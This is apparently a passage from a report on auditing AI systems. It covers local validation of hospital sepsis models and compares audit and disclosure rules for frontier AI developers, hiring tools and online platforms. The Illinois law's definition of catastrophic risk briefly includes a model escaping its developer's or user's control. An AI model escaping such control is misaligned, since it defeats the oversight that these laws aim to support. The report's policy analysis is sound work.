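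The share of patients who have the condition also affects how many of a tool's alerts are correct. Suppose a tool catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, about 28% of those flagged will have it. At a hospital where only 2% do, about 11% will. An auditor could correctly report the tool's error rates at the first hospital, and nearly nine in ten alerts at the second would still be false.

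The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning system would be especially useful at these hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally. A hospital can test a tool by running it silently for a few months, recording its scores without showing alerts to staff. Showing alerts can change the result. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, the patient may then meet the formal definition of sepsis, and the model will seem to have been right. The four health systems couldn't avoid this problem entirely because they already relied on sepsis alerts to care for patients.

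A hospital that validates an AI product also has to repeat the test. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The model may have become less accurate when patients arrived with a new disease, and a validation from the previous year could not have revealed this.

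Small hospitals will find this difficult. If a tool catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which is wide but still useful. At a hospital where 2.2% of visits involve sepsis, collecting 100 cases takes about 4,500 visits. Several small hospitals could pool their results to reach that number sooner, provided their patients were similar enough for one threshold to work at all of them.

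## Laws and pledges that call for audits

Most hospitals that test their own AI tools do so by choice, as do most AI companies that hire auditors. A few laws now require audits. Others only require companies to publish information about their own safety work, so readers still have to trust what the companies write.

| Law or pledge | Who it covers | What becomes public | Outside check | Binding? |
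|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety framework, reports on new models | None | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same | None | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Summaries in some cases | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Only on companies that sign |
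| White House accord | Six companies | No audit report promised | An external auditor | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Summary of a bias audit | Bias audit within the past year | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Audit reports | Yearly audit | Yes |

### Publication laws in California and New York

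California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, assess the risks and tell the state about serious incidents, according to the law firm Cooley. Both also let the state attorney general take companies to court. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

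Laws like these can prevent late safety reports, such as Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish its report by the day it releases the model.

Neither law requires an audit. If a company ran ten tests and published only the best result, the state would probably find out only if an employee reported it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits of developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

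### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the support of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely following those of California and New York, with the audit as the most notable addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no equivalent audit requirement in the other two states.

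The audits in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. The audits do not cover a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model.

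A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. The law sets no deadline for completing the audit. The duty to have a published framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an audit early that year would have little conduct to examine. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording is less demanding than it sounds, because frontier AI still lacks detailed, generally accepted audit criteria. The law also doesn't specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

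To keep auditors independent, the law forbids the auditor and the company to have a financial interest in each other, as well as fees that depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and can hire a different one the next year. The law does not explicitly stop an auditor from selling the company other services, although a court might decide that a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

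The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying and note-taking. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. A good auditor would ask for both, but a company could argue that it only has to provide documents.

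### What the auditor reports

The audit report must cover:

- whether the company has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and, where relevant, advice on how to improve
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the job of compliance and enough power to do it
- who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
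- the methods used and the kind of information examined.

The lead auditor signs the report. Requiring the report to list methods and conflicts of interest improves on the usual practice, because readers can then tell whether an audit involved a few interviews or months of work.

The text of the law limits the audit to compliance with a single section, although Levi et al. and Cooley both describe it as a check of compliance with the whole law. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are elsewhere in the law. An auditor would check whether the company has a procedure for responding to incidents, since the framework must include one, but doesn't have to check whether the company reported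 every incident to the state.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This gives the public more than Adam's Law, under which companies publish only a summary of their child safety audits. But the state receives the same redacted copy as the public, so if a company removed an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret, the attorney general might need a lawsuit to find out.

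### Penalties

A company that skips the audit or violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of a year's revenue, so the fines matter less than the bad publicity would.

A first fine could also be smaller than the cost of an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more. A company that cared only about money would buy the cheapest audit that met the law's requirements.

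Companies have other reasons to worry about what an auditor writes. Cooley warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to consider which documents legal privilege might protect. The firm sells this kind of advice, but the risk is real and could make employees less open with auditors. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, which would help an honest company fix problems early, though another company could use trial audits to find the most lenient auditor.

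### Safety or consistency?

Under the Illinois law, an auditor will mostly judge a company against a framework that the company wrote. The law lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protection of model weights, but lets the company decide what to say about each.

Suppose two developers test whether their models can break into computer networks without help, and each model succeeds on 30 of 100 simulated networks. In its framework, Company A promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time, while Company B sets the threshold at 50%. Both release their models without extra safeguards. Company A has broken its framework and could be fined, but Company B gets a favourable report even though its model is just as dangerous.

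This gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. Company A could raise its threshold to 40% before its next release. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the law gives nobody the power to reject the justification.

The audit would still be useful, because an auditor could check the records to see whether managers ignored a threshold. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the framework says. An auditor who found that a company had published one good score and left out nine bad ones could report a breach of that rule, unless the company had acted reasonably and in good faith. But the audit tests safety only as far as the company's own thresholds are sensible.

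It also covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm from a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to thousands of suicidal users in separate conversations would not meet this definition, and the chatbot's developer could still get a perfect audit report.

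### Who may call themselves an auditor

Some bills deal with the auditors instead of the companies. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier, so the state would have had to check the certifiers' work closely. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns outside verification of AI.

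The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require anyone conducting a state-mandated AI audit to register with a state agency first, and would let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. SB 53 requires no audits, so the register would matter mainly for Adam's Law. A chatbot company could use it to find auditors but not to judge their quality.

Bills to regulate frontier AI were also pending in Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Illinois can let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits instead of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent. This would spare companies two audits of the same work. A federal law with no audit requirement couldn't replace the Illinois audit in this way, although Congress could still override state law directly.

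### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

For the most capable models, companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as testing it themselves. A company doesn't need outsiders if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks have already been properly assessed, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

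The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can do this work. But a company that offers evaluators poor access or little time may find that nobody suitable applies. The code also calls for evaluation rather than a full audit, so outside evaluators don't necessarily check whether the company reported its own tests honestly. The European Commission can do more, since the AI Act lets it demand documents and evaluate models itself.

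### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he told government agencies the same day to do the same.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Companies should:

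1. monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
2. have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
4. have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed.

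This structure is sensible, and banks have long used a similar one. Its third layer could also go beyond the Illinois audit, because an auditor who asks whether controls work has to check more than whether the company followed its own framework.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

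The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, and the White House announced some in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

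Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no deadline requires an auditor to finish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will presumably use. An auditor hired early could criticise weak standards before the company adopts them, but one who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work.

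The White House's statement creates a similar problem because it has the internal team and the external auditor "monitor model safety", whereas under the accord the auditor assesses the company's own controls. If an auditor does part of the monitoring, someone else should check that part.

Audit firms have criticised the accord for not defining independence. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, says the accord might count an assessment as independent even if the evaluator helped design the controls, agreed to a narrow scope and then wrote a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Gujarat's cheap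 audits were an example of this undercutting.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies would then help decide who is independent enough to audit them.

Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The public will know that the company has an auditor but will see the findings only if the company publishes them.

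### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results.

The audit consists mostly of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then dividing each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer might then face a discrimination lawsuit.

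In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use the kind of tool it regulates. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers are the first to judge whether their own tools do.

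The city did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints was likely to fail because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved.

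Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Large frontier developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the state will publish the list. There are also very few of them, and most are famous, so journalists will notice if one fails to post an audit report. Illinois could still repeat the city's other mistake of requiring a measurement without deciding what result would be unacceptable.

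### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because it requires yearly audits of some of the same companies. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each pays for its own audit. The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or the year after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will fix them or why it won't.

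Most of the first audit reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote many of them. The auditors reached negative conclusions about several platforms on particular duties, and the public could read those conclusions, which no AI developer's system card had made possible.

The auditors had more trouble with broad questions. The law requires platforms to assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to children or elections, and take reasonable measures against them, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. Under the EU's audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks but has few accepted alternatives. Auditors in Illinois will have the same difficulty with companies' frameworks.

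Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating at the time. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon have contradicted them. But an independent opinion would have been most valuable on these duties because they were the most disputed.

The Commission can investigate and fine companies without waiting for an audit. It began investigating the social network X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports, and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for keeping a poor public record of its advertisements. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.
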